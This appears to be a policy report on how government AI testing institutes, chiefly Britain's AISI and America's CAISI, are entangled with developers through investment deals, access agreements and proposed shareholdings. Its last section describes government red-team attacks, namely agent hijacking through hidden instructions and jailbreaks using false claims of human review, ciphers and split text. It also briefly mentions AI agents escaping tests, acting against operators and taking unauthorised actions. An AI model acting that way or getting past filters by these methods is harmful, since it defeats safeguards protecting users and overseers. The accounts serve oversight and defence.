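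The regulation in question seems to have been copyright law, so the pause is not evidence that OpenAI was punishing Britain for AISI's work. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before an expected share listing. Still, OpenAI publicly linked an investment that ministers wanted to rules that ministers control. A company could privately link an investment to safety testing in the same way, and a government that wanted the project to resume might be swayed.

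Ministers have made such investment a public measure of success. In its press release on the Google DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) credited a British-American technology pact with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. According to the notes below the release, the memorandum includes no financial commitments. Companies had committed the £24.25 billion, not spent it, and Stargate UK shows that a commitment does not guarantee spending.

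### The American agreements

The American agreements focus more narrowly on testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Each gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement does not mention investment, data centres or public services. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

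The stated purposes had changed by the time CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said the new agreements would support voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". They also allow testing in classified settings. The 2024 announcement described its tests as building on President Biden's executive order on safe AI, while the 2026 announcement says the renegotiated partnerships reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

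Press reports differ on which agreements CAISI renegotiated. MeriTalk identified them as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described a renegotiated deal with the three newer partners. MeriTalk is probably right, because NIST wrote of "previously announced partnerships" and had already announced the 2024 agreements.

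NIST's announcements only summarise the five agreements, so outsiders cannot tell what changed in the renegotiation, or whether a developer may read a report before publication, block parts of it, or end the arrangement after a bad result. Britain has published more, but not on these points. Its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic mention each company's existing partnership with AISI without setting out the terms. Google DeepMind has a second agreement, with AISI itself, which the company has described in a blog post. Outsiders can therefore see how Britain combines its commercial hopes with testing, but not the rules under which either institute gets its models.

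According to NIST's announcement, evaluators from across the US government may also take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through a task force of national security experts from different agencies. This is a cheap way for a centre with a small budget to get specialists. But it may also bring in people whose own agencies use the models, which matters to anyone worried about customers' influence.

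### What each side can withdraw

When an institute needs a developer's permission to test its models, the developer can influence the institute's reports without threatening anyone. Suppose that AISI finds an embarrassing weakness in a company's model and drafts a frank report. Its staff know they will see the next model only if the company sends it. If the company normally sends three models a year, and a frank report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing a year's access, AISI loses an average of 0.6 tests by publishing it. Removing one paragraph would do AISI no harm that outsiders would notice. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a conscientious director could soften a report and believe that the public gained by it.

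Developers also have something to lose. Having seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, a developer that wants government contracts or help with a data centre would not want a reputation for snubbing the government's testers, so it would hesitate to cut off an institute over one bad report.

However, the two pressures do not cancel out. The developer wants to avoid embarrassment, the institute wants access to the next model, and ministers want the investment. All three can get what they want if the developer quietly fixes the fault and nobody publishes the finding. That may also be good for the model's users, but a foreign government would never learn about the fault or whether the fix worked.

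AISI has sometimes resisted this temptation. It published the unauthorised actions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took during its own tests in July 2026, although it depended on both companies for access. But those actions had affected real people outside the institute, so AISI would have found it hard to keep quiet. The case is therefore weaker evidence of its independence than a voluntary report on a hidden flaw would be.

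### Washington asks developers to wait

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to some models. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe described AISI's earlier access as patronage that depended on the companies and, officials had begun to suspect, on the US government.

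On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation: "Because they're American companies." This explanation concerns who should go first and does not criticise AISI's methods or security. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

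The White House soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the interruption may have been longer, at least for Anthropic's models.

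The British government presented the outcome as continuity. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI (Narayan, 2026). He said the effort ran from a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The statement does not mention the White House's request, or whether Britain offered anything in return for the request's withdrawal.

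Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic broke its published memorandum with Britain, because neither text promised AISI a model. It is harder to say whether Google would have kept its promise of priority access in the face of a similar request. The reports name OpenAI and Anthropic but do not make clear whether the White House also approached Google.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI, and the White House's request explains the timing at least as well as retaliation would. Some readers might still suspect it, because the institute had published its account of the July incidents by 7 September and the Financial Times story about Mythos 5.1 appeared in the same week. AISI's staff may not know for certain whether it was retaliation, and the doubt alone could make them more careful.

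The episode weakens a relying state's best check on American results, which is to compare them with British ones. AISI can offer a second opinion on an unreleased American model only if the American government does not object, and the White House now knows that developers will hold models back when it asks. Before contradicting an American finding on an important model, AISI would have to consider how both the company and the American government would react.

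In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed the lack of a legal power to demand models among ten gaps in British policy. It also pointed out that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, so even a new law might not apply to them.

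### AISI moves to the centre of government

By the time of this quarrel, AISI had moved to a different department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the other departments. The Cabinet Office now leads AI adoption across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce, which reports to the prime minister, is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services.

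DSIT had already combined promotion and testing in the same way, so the reorganisation did not create the conflict of interest, but it did bring both functions closer to the prime minister. In the accountants' terms, the conflict poses threats of advocacy and self-review.

The break-up of DSIT reduced the overlap in one respect. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, moved to the culture department and took the government's in-house team of AI developers with it. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop reasonably objects that scattering responsibility for AI makes coordination harder. But the separation may help impartiality, because the people who build public services on a developer's model no longer share a department with the people who test it.

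The same minister may still deal with both promoting AI and testing it. Narayan belongs both to the Cabinet Office, which houses AISI, and to the business department, which supports new industries and investment. In his statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he begins with AI's promise for growth, medicine and public services and says Britain should seize the opportunity. He then turns to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests or acted against their operators' wishes, and to AISI's role in providing "independent evidence".

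Narayan told parliament that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete in AISI's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving faster still. He also included AISI's own incident. But he added that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents, a reassuring judgement for a government that wants more people to use AI agents. Later in the same statement he said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' security standards. A foreign official who read only the reassurance would see less risk than one who read both passages.

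The statement of 12 October mixed the roles again. After describing AISI's independent tests, Narayan announced the urgent extension of a programme that uses advanced AI to strengthen government computer systems. Pilots in 18 departments had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of software code. This is a good use of the technology, but it gives the Cabinet Office its own reasons to want reliable models and to stay on good terms with their suppliers. The statement does not name those suppliers.

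AISI could take on more promotional work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support government purchasing and help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has much to offer besides early tests of new models, and that a wider role would make it less dependent on developers' goodwill. But if AISI had helped British firms win business, it would find it awkward to criticise their work.

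### Matt Clifford's two posts

A dispute over one appointment shows how the British government handles a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The government's memorandum with OpenAI follows the plan's ambitions, and its memorandum with Google DeepMind is meant to help deliver the plan. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it related to AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair.

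Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing someone from particular decisions.

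The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the code of conduct for members of public boards (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The public learned of the new job on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) contrasted Clifford's stated reason, that he did not want to distract from ARIA's work, with a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

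Clifford was to remain as chair until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report fortnightly to the department on how the safeguards were working. McDonald also asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process for handling conflicts of interest. He did not say directly whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, and he left Onwurah's questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

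ARIA does not test models for AISI, so none of this casts doubt on a particular result. But a relying state should be concerned that officials knew of the conflict for a month and considered it manageable, and that the arrangement then collapsed within days of becoming public. The officials may have been right that recusal would work, but an outsider would have had no reason to ask about the conflict while the government was managing it in private. Foreign governments that knew Clifford as the author of British policy may now also meet him as Anthropic's representative.

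### The department that tests and exports

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a more direct interest in what foreign governments think of American AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which required the department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for sale abroad, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they hope to sell to. The government can then support the packages it chooses with diplomacy and help with finance.

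A state that relies on CAISI's tests may therefore also be a potential customer for the products CAISI tests. Suppose a government in Southeast Asia is offered a package built around an American model and wants an independent opinion of its safety. The Commerce Department promotes the package, and its testing centre, CAISI, is the most likely source of an American opinion. The sale could be lost if CAISI criticises the model, and a harsh report on a Chinese competitor could help to win it. The AI Action Plan, which shaped CAISI's renegotiated agreements, also calls for exporting American AI to allies.

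The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is responsible for all these tasks. His department runs the exports programme, controls exports of dangerous technology, holds the government's shares in the chipmaker Intel, and oversees CAISI through NIST. He also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Companies seem to like that arrangement. A representative of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for this work. Such praise does not prove that CAISI is lenient, since firms may simply prefer one competent office to several. But CAISI would be of little use to the secretary as a point of contact if firms came to avoid it.

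CAISI's place within NIST gives its testing some protection from pressure to promote exports. NIST has more than 120 years' experience of measurement, and its reputation depends on getting measurements right. Exporters benefit from that reputation too, because a certificate from a laboratory known to favour its own country's goods would persuade few buyers. A sensible commerce secretary would therefore leave the testers alone. But a reputation for reliability brings its benefits over many years, and a secretary may want a particular sale this month. There is no public evidence that the exports programme has altered a CAISI result.

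### What closeness buys

The best argument for these arrangements is that a tester without close ties to the developer would know much less. Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since the institute opened in November 2023. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company's account of its separate research agreement, describes sharing its private models, data and ideas with AISI and publishing joint reports. One subject is monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A developer's engineers can tell testers how they trained a model to reason and where the written version may mislead, which outsiders with only the public product would have to guess.

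Close ties between testers and developers have also made models safer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. When a developer fixes one, every customer benefits, including banks in countries that never see the test report. Strictly separating testers from developers might make AISI look more independent but leave more of these vulnerabilities unfixed.

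These benefits come mostly from contact between researchers, such as when a developer's engineer explains a model's training to AISI. They do not require the same memorandum to cover data centres, or the same department to promote AI to the civil service.

Still, the wider ties probably help an institute get access to models. Google promised AISI priority access in an agreement that also gave the company a route into government departments, and it might have offered less to an institute without those ties. When the White House intervened in September, AISI needed ministers who could raise the matter with Washington and with the companies' leaders. A more independent institute might have waited longer for its models. But because AISI regained its access through ministers, it has one more reason to avoid embarrassing them.

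## Government shares and subsidies in AI companies

By early December 2026, neither the British nor the American government had announced a direct shareholding in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The American government owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and its officials have discussed taking shares in AI developers. A British public fund invests in domestic AI firms. Canada and South Korea help developers get computing power.

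When a government owns shares in an AI company, an adverse finding by its testing institute can lower their value. A government that only hopes to receive shares cannot lose money on them yet, but its officials have a reason to stay on good terms with the company offering them. A subsidy without shares earns the government no profit, though the officials who chose the company will want it to succeed.

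### Intel and other shares the US government holds

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in Intel, worth about $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share. Morin (2026) explains in a newsletter that the government converted into shares a defence award and grants that Intel had not yet received under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The subsidy originally gave the government no shares.

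Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% during a broad rally in chip stocks. If that rise is measured from the price the government paid, the government's stake would be worth about $44 billion.

Intel matters here mainly as a precedent. It makes chips rather than frontier models, and neither AISI nor CAISI tests it. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also houses CAISI, but a single evaluation is unlikely to change how many chips the world buys. The government took a passive stake with no board seat, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO*, and Intel later warned that having the government as an owner created business risks.

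The Trump administration has made similar deals outside AI. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to give nine quantum-computing companies $2.013 billion in return for shares. The Statesman's *Explained* describes these agreements as letters of intent, so the government did not yet own the shares.

A government can also have a financial interest in a company without owning any of it. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Export licences depend on a national security judgement, and under this deal the government earns money only if it judges a sale safe enough to allow. This arrangement is closer to the problem in AI testing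 than the Intel stake is, because the payment depends directly on the decision.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and businesses using AI, and could pay the returns to American households. Semafor reported that Altman imagined a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the government set up for children in 2025.

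Trump took up the idea publicly on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that it would make the American people partners in the AI revolution and "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He promised only to look into it. Fortune (2026) reported that people in the industry were then discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, which companies would donate rather than sell.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. The newspaper described the talks as conceptual and said that a deal might need an act of Congress. The government's stake in Intel was easier to arrange because the CHIPS Act provided a legal basis.

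Anthropic appears to have stayed out of the talks. A source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic does support wider ownership of capital, and in a policy paper it argued for universal investment accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. It could support such accounts without giving the government any of its own shares.

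Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more than Altman offered. On 2 June he announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the fund, so the payments depend on the companies remaining very profitable.

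The timing of OpenAI's offer is awkward. The report of it appeared six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6. Altman had raised the idea with Lutnick and Bessent, the commerce and treasury secretaries, both involved in the government's oversight of new models. According to Tom's Hardware, Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Both secretaries therefore knew of a possible gift worth tens of billions of dollars from a company whose product was under review.

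There is no evidence that the offer influenced the government's approval of the release on 8 July, and Altman had been making the same pitch long before GPT-5.6 existed. Even so, a conflict of interest existed before OpenAI had transferred any shares. Morin argues that in any other regulated industry, ethics rules exist to prevent such a large voluntary transfer from a company to its supervisor. Giving the money to the public makes the offer more attractive, but officials would still get the credit.

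By early December no one had announced a deal, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. It is unclear whether the talks with OpenAI have ended. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. At that price a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company was struggling to complete the round. Donating the stake would not bring OpenAI any cash, but it would give the government another reason to help the company through a crisis.

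### What a delayed release would cost

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, making a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion. A government with that stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper if it held back a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth.

| Share of OpenAI | Value at $852 billion | Loss if OpenAI's value falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
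| 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion |

The loss on a 5% stake would be about 426 times the $10 million that CAISI was to receive in 2026, and nearly nine times AISI's entire multi-year funding of £360 million (about $480 million). An official defending a test result would be arguing over enough money to fund the testers for decades.

A fall of a tenth is a large assumption, however. Suppose that investors discount future profits by 15% a year, so that $115 next year is worth $100 now. A delay would then have to push back all of OpenAI's profits by about nine months to cut its value by a tenth. The release of GPT-5.6 was approved 12 days after OpenAI announced its limited preview. Even if every future profit arrived that much later, OpenAI's value would fall by less than 0.5%. A 5% stake would lose about $195 million, which is still almost 20 times CAISI's budget.

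Investors may react more strongly than this arithmetic implies, because customers may leave for a rival or the government may restrict the next model too. Share prices can also fall sharply without any safety finding. Nvidia lost 7.8% of its value on 4 December 2026, when investors were worried about OpenAI's slow growth and about questions its chief executive had faced in the Senate.

$4.3 billion is less than 0.1% of the federal government's annual spending, so a president deciding whether to release a dangerous model could reasonably ignore it. The people managing the shares would find it harder to ignore, because their performance would depend on the value of a few companies. The stake would therefore influence a decision more if those managers had a say in it.

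Taxes already give the government a large financial interest in OpenAI. If the company's $852 billion valuation represents future profits after the 21% federal corporation tax, the tax on those profits is worth about $226 billion today (852 × 0.21 ÷ 0.79). If the valuation fell by a tenth, the Treasury would lose about $22.6 billion in future tax, more than five times what it would lose on a 5% shareholding. The real figure would be lower, because OpenAI can set past losses against future profits and will pay some of its tax abroad.

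Governments already have a financial interest in AI companies through future taxes, which weakens the claim that a 5% stake would give a neutral government a reason to be lenient. But those taxes have no daily quoted price, and no official is responsible for protecting the tax revenue from one company. Owning shares would make the same interest more visible and put someone in charge of it.

### One developer or all of them

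The conflict also depends on which companies the government owns shares in. Suppose that testers find a fault in OpenAI's model, customers move to Anthropic, and $85.2 billion of value moves with them. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would lose about $4.3 billion. If it owned 5% of both companies, it would lose nothing, because the gain on Anthropic would cancel out the loss on OpenAI.

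Altman's plan for every developer to contribute the same percentage would harm impartiality less than a deal with OpenAI alone. If the US government held a stake only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to treat OpenAI leniently and Anthropic severely, and it has already quarrelled with Anthropic. Equal stakes would remove most of the financial reason to prefer one American company to another.

These holdings would not make the government neutral about AI. If testers found a weakness that all the leading American models shared, all the holdings could lose value at once. Customers might also switch to models from Chinese companies, in which the US government would own no shares. A state that relies on CAISI's tests could then have more confidence in its comparisons between American developers than in its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

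### Why this differs from rescuing a bank

Governments have owned companies they regulate before. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US Treasury bought large parts of the banking system and most of General Motors. *The Shareholder's Brake*, by the anonymous newsletter writer scenarica, argues that in those cases the shareholder and the regulator both wanted solvent banks and a profitable car maker. Safety testing of AI can put the two roles in conflict, because it can lead the regulator to demand that a company not sell its best product.

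The contrast is real, but scenarica overstates it. A bank regulator may require more capital than shareholders want, and a car recall costs the carmaker's owner money, but the company usually goes on selling its main product. A carmaker can repair a faulty part and keep most of the car's value, and a bank with more capital is less likely to fail.

A frontier model loses its advantage quickly. If a rival releases a better model in four months, a developer that delays its own release by three months loses most of the time its model could have led the market. Some dangers also can't be fixed quickly. When testers find that a model is unusually good at hacking, the company may be unable to remove that ability without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

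The Treasury also meant the rescues to be temporary, and planned to sell its shares once the companies recovered. A fund that paid households a dividend every year would have to keep its shares, and voters would come to expect the money. A safety decision that reduced the payment would then be unpopular even with people who had never used the model.

Unlike ordinary shareholders, a government pays for much of the damage when something goes wrong, which gives it a strong reason to be cautious. If holding back a model avoided a 1% chance of a cyberattack costing the country $1 trillion, the expected saving would be $10 billion. That is more than twice the paper loss of $4.3 billion, so a well-informed government owner would hold the model back.

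The same calculation can give a different result when the damage falls abroad. Suppose the likely targets were foreign banks, and the expected damage was $2 billion in the United States and $8 billion elsewhere. A US government that counted only domestic losses would release the model. A relying state should therefore worry most about an American shareholding when the danger is mainly to other countries, such as attacks on software that Americans have already stopped using.

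### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership argue that citizens should share the profits of a technology that may threaten their jobs. The amounts are small. A 5% stake worth $42.6 billion comes to about $125 for each American, and a fund paying out 5% annually would give each of them about $6 a year. Adding a 5% stake in Anthropic, which Landymore says was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, would raise the annual payment to about $17.

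Sanders's plan could significantly raise household incomes, but only because the government would own half of the companies. A dividend large enough to matter to voters would also matter to the politicians who decide on a release, so the conflict of interest grows with the benefit. Some investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a public relations stunt, and the small size of the likely payment supports that view.

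Shares could also give the government inside information. The owner of a large stake in a private company can negotiate access to its accounts and plans, which might reveal that a developer was cutting its safety staff or rushing a launch. But testers mainly need access to models and the engineers who trained them. A testing agreement can provide both without the government owning shares, and a shareholder has no automatic right to either.

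Inside information becomes a problem once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, because an unpublished test result could move the price. If a government fund sold its shares shortly before an institute reported a serious flaw, it would profit at the expense of investors who did not know about it. The sale would look suspicious even if the fund had not known either. The government could forbid the fund to trade on test results, but the institute would still have to be careful about who saw its drafts.

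The remaining argument for government shares is voting power. Tom's Hardware reported that Sanders wants the government to hold 50% of the companies' voting shares, which could let it block a reckless plan from within. It could also use those votes to make the companies release models sooner or favour military products. A 5% stake would give it little power to do any of these things. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the board when the company restructured in October 2025. The government was also able to delay GPT-5.6 without using shareholder votes.

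Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, gave the main objection in comments to NOTUS, which first reported the talks: "the government would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" (quoted in WinBuzzer). CAISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, so the objection applies first to the officials who can. It also applies to CAISI because those officials control its leadership and decide what it may publish.

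Critics on the right fear that the government will interfere too much with companies it owns, while Purser fears that it will enforce the rules too little. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, objected that the deal would give the government more control over a leading industry, though the statement treats an early conversation as a move already under way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. A government could both interfere too much and enforce too little, by pressing a company to serve government agencies while overlooking risks to other users.

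Governments can share the gains without this form of ownership. Axios mentions a tax on tokens and a claim on companies' pre-tax income. Scenarica argues that taxation keeps the regulator independent, but the calculation above shows that a taxing government also loses money when it delays a profitable model. A tax on the whole economy, or a fund that owned thousands of companies, would do much more to weaken the government's financial interest in any one developer.

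### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic firms. Since the summer's reorganisation, the Cabinet Office and the business department have shared responsibility for it, according to Raconteur. Narayan, the AI minister, works across both departments, so the fund and AISI have separate roles but are under the same minister.

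The direct conflict is currently small. AISI mostly tests models from large American companies, while the fund invests in British companies. The fund is worth about $669 million, less than a sixth of the paper loss in the OpenAI example. An AISI report would be unlikely to affect the fund's value unless a British startup built a frontier model or sold products that depend heavily on one.

The overlap could grow through Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Raconteur associates with the fund. Isomorphic came out of Google DeepMind, and both belong to Alphabet. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic and also runs Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. Ministers who wanted Isomorphic to expand in Britain would therefore be dealing with some of the same people as AISI's testers. However, a stake in Isomorphic would not give Britain a share of Gemini's profits, and a bad report on Gemini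 would probably do little harm to a drug company.

The fund could also push AISI to evaluate some companies' models more harshly. If the fund backed a British competitor of OpenAI, a harsh evaluation of OpenAI's model might help the British company win customers. That incentive is weak while AISI depends on American developers for access, and no published result suggests that it has had any effect. A state that relies on AISI's evaluations could watch for this bias by checking whether AISI tests the fund's companies and discloses the government's financial interest when it does.

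### Four other countries

France, Canada, South Korea and Singapore all have testing institutes and have put public money into AI companies. This matters to a state that relies on British or American test results and hopes to replace them with another country's.

| Country | Who holds the interest | Who tests | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sovereign AI fund, under two departments | AISI, in the Cabinet Office | Different teams, but the same minister |
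| France | Bpifrance, a public investment bank, in Mistral | INESIA, a network of public bodies | A separate bank, but the economy ministry is involved in both |
| Canada | The industry ministry, through a subsidy, and public investors, in Cohere | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Partly outside researchers, but the ministry houses the institute |
| South Korea | Science ministry, through its national model programme | AI Safety Institute, in a public research institute | A separate organisation, but the same ministry oversees it |
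| Singapore | GIC and Temasek, state investors, in Anthropic | AI Safety Institute, at a university | Different ministries, and investors that choose their own holdings |

The French public bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral, France's leading AI developer, including in the September 2025 funding round, which raised €1.7 billion and valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The French state owns half of Bpifrance, and a public financial institution owns the other half. France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. INESIA has no legal identity of its own and coordinates existing bodies, including the cyber security agency and the national metrology laboratory. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and a directorate of the economy ministry steer it.

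The economy ministry therefore helps to guide the testers and also has an interest in Mistral's success. In February 2025 President Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Foreign readers would have reason to be careful with a French report that compared the two chatbots. But Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so other countries can repeat tests on those.

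Canada subsidizes an AI company and also holds shares in it through state-owned institutions. In December 2024 the federal government promised Cohere, a Toronto developer, up to C$240 million for computing power, but took no direct stake in return. The government-owned Business Development Bank of Canada invested in Cohere in September 2025. PSP Investments, a state-owned company that manages federal employees' pensions, had led an earlier funding round.

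The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to the federal industry ministry, which also runs the computing programme. The institute's budget is C$50 million over five years, about a fifth of what the government promised to Cohere. CIFAR, an independent research organisation, runs part of the institute's research. This gives some scientists a degree of distance from the ministry, but it does little to make the institute's own decisions about whether to test Cohere's models more independent. In August 2025 the government also agreed to explore using Cohere's products in the public service, so it could become the company's customer as well as its backer.

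South Korea designed its programme so that the government would judge the companies it supports. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models, offered them computing power, data and help with recruiting, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter because its model was not original enough. The ministry was thus willing to publicly reject one of the country's largest technology companies.

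That is encouraging, but the competition judged quality and originality more than danger, and its rules required some teams to lose. Officials can eliminate a team and still praise the programme, but they will find it harder to criticise the winners after the ministry has spent years presenting them as national champions. South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of a public research institute that the same ministry oversees, so its reports on the winning models will test its independence better than the eliminations did.

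Singapore has invested in a foreign developer, Anthropic. GIC, which manages the government's foreign reserves, co-led the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Temasek, an investment company owned by the finance ministry, also took part. Returns from both investors help fund Singapore's public spending. The country's AI Safety Institute is at Nanyang Technological University and gets support from the digital ministry's agencies. GIC and Temasek answer to the finance side of government and choose their own investments, so the institute is more separate from the state's investors than in the other four countries.

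The state as a whole still has an interest in Anthropic. GIC had helped lead the company's funding round only three months before the government warned the owners of critical infrastructure about Mythos. The government acted on bad news about Anthropic's model despite the shareholding, although a warning about the model's power may not have lowered the value of the company's shares.

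## What the published test results show about bias

If a government's ties to AI developers bias its institute, the institute's published results should be too mild on those developers and too harsh on their foreign competitors. AISI and CAISI have published enough to check this partially. Both found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and AISI reported alarming hacking ability in both companies' models. CAISI was harsh on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 but more balanced about Chinese models in 2026. The institutes treated partners and rivals most differently in who announced the findings and which models CAISI chose for comparison.

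### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude's filters

In July 2025 CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a customer. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. This attack worked about half the time, and it could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

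According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, AISI had been testing the company's protections against biological misuse since May and had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some involved universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI describes fixes that followed some of the reports but does not say that it fixed every weakness.

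On the same day, Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes how government testers got past its filters. They falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed a request, wrote harmful requests in cipher, and split forbidden text into harmless-looking pieces. After one jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its protections instead of patching the single fault. Anthropic gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how often any of these attacks worked.

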